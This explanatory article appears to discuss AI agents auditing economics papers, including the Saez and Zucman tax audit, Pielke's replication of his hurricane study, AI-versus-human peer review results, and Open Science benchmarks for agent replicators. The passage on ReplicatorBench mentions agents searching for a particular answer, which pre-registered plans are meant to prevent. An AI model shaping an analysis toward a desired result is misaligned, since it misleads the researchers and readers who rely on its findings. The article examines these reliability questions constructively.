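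The other example concerns who bears the cost of corporate tax. Saez and Zucman assume that shareholders bear all of it, and find that the total tax rate of the richest 1% of Americans has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1950. Government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of the cost, which would make the fall 8 to 10 points. An agent can calculate both results, but re-running the analysis can't show which assumption is right.

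The audit also reports that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction (703 of 722) made a paper's claim look stronger than it should. This might mean that Saez and Zucman tend to make choices that favour their conclusions. But the agents graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's main claim, so they may have paid less attention to mistakes that made a claim too weak. Running the same procedure on papers by economists who oppose wealth taxes would help to separate the two explanations and to show whether these authors are unusual.

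Agents may also be unreliable at finding errors in economics research. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes a test by Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published theory papers, each with a known error. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance. This suggests that a person should check the audit's findings before anyone acts on them. It doesn't show that the audit is wrong, because Toda used earlier models and checking a proof is different from recalculating a tax estimate.

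Answering an audit of this size takes far longer than publishing it. If Saez and Zucman spent ten minutes on each of the 2,035 problems, they would need about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Pielke says the website didn't include the code and data behind the audit, so readers couldn't easily check the findings either.

A journal or conference could refuse to act on an accusation based on an audit by AI agents until the accuser published the code, the data, the agents' instructions and the findings the agents discarded. Authors could then re-run the audit and concentrate on the problems it found again.

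### Pielke on cheap replication

Pielke takes no side in the dispute over Saez and Zucman, but he thinks it shows how quality control in science is about to change. Most published research receives little scrutiny because checking it has been slow and tedious and earns scientists little credit. Now that AI has made replication much easier, he expects far more of it, with many people posting their results online without going through a journal. He argues that replicators must let other people replicate their work too, so that readers can tell which of the reported errors are real.

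A replication of his own work shows why the details matter. In 1999, Pielke and Chris Landsea reported that hurricanes did more damage in the United States during La Niña years than during El Niño years, which are opposite phases of a climate cycle in the Pacific. In 2026, Pielke used Claude Code to repeat the analysis:

| Years from 1925 to 1997 | La Niña | Neutral | El Niño |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 paper | 22 | 29 | 22 |
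| 2026 replication | 23 | 30 | 20 |

Pielke explains that these counts differ because he used a newer temperature record and a threshold of 0.5°C instead of 0.4°C. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that the original paper had misclassified several years. The main finding held for the original years and for the 28 hurricane seasons since. Pielke had an advantage over most replicators because he already knew how he had done the original analysis.

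To show how capable AI checkers have become, Pielke cites a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington that compared AI reviews of papers with paid human reviews. An AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 comparisons, and former journal editors preferred it in 26 out of 30. The editors' preferences are better evidence than the AI judge's. King and Worthington also counted fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews. But the study compared reviews of manuscripts, not replications, and it doesn't show how often an agent would be right when it reports an error in a published paper.

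Pielke is probably right that running a replication now takes far less time and money, at least for studies that need only data and a computer. He also says that human experts still have to judge how much each discrepancy matters. The time and money needed for that work have not fallen as much. If agents report many more possible errors and the number of experts stays the same, unresolved accusations will accumulate.

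### What institutions have adopted

Two conferences, STAI-X and MLSys, made automated checks part of their procedures in 2026.

The Center for Open Science is working on how to tell whether an agent is a competent replicator. It plans to test agents as replicators, peer reviewers and discoverers of new results. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports the programme, which involves researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Old Dominion University and the University of Notre Dame.

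ReplicatorBench, which covers the first role, requires agents to register a plan before they run an analysis and grades them partly on whether they follow it. This discourages them from searching for a particular answer.

The Center is developing a benchmark for robustness, or whether a result holds when researchers analyse the same data in other justifiable ways. It will test whether agents choose between such analyses consistently and explain their choices. Auditors need this skill for cases like the Saez and Zucman papers, where most of the serious problems were contested choices. The programme doesn't offer to check papers on request, but a journal or replication service could use its benchmarks to choose agents.
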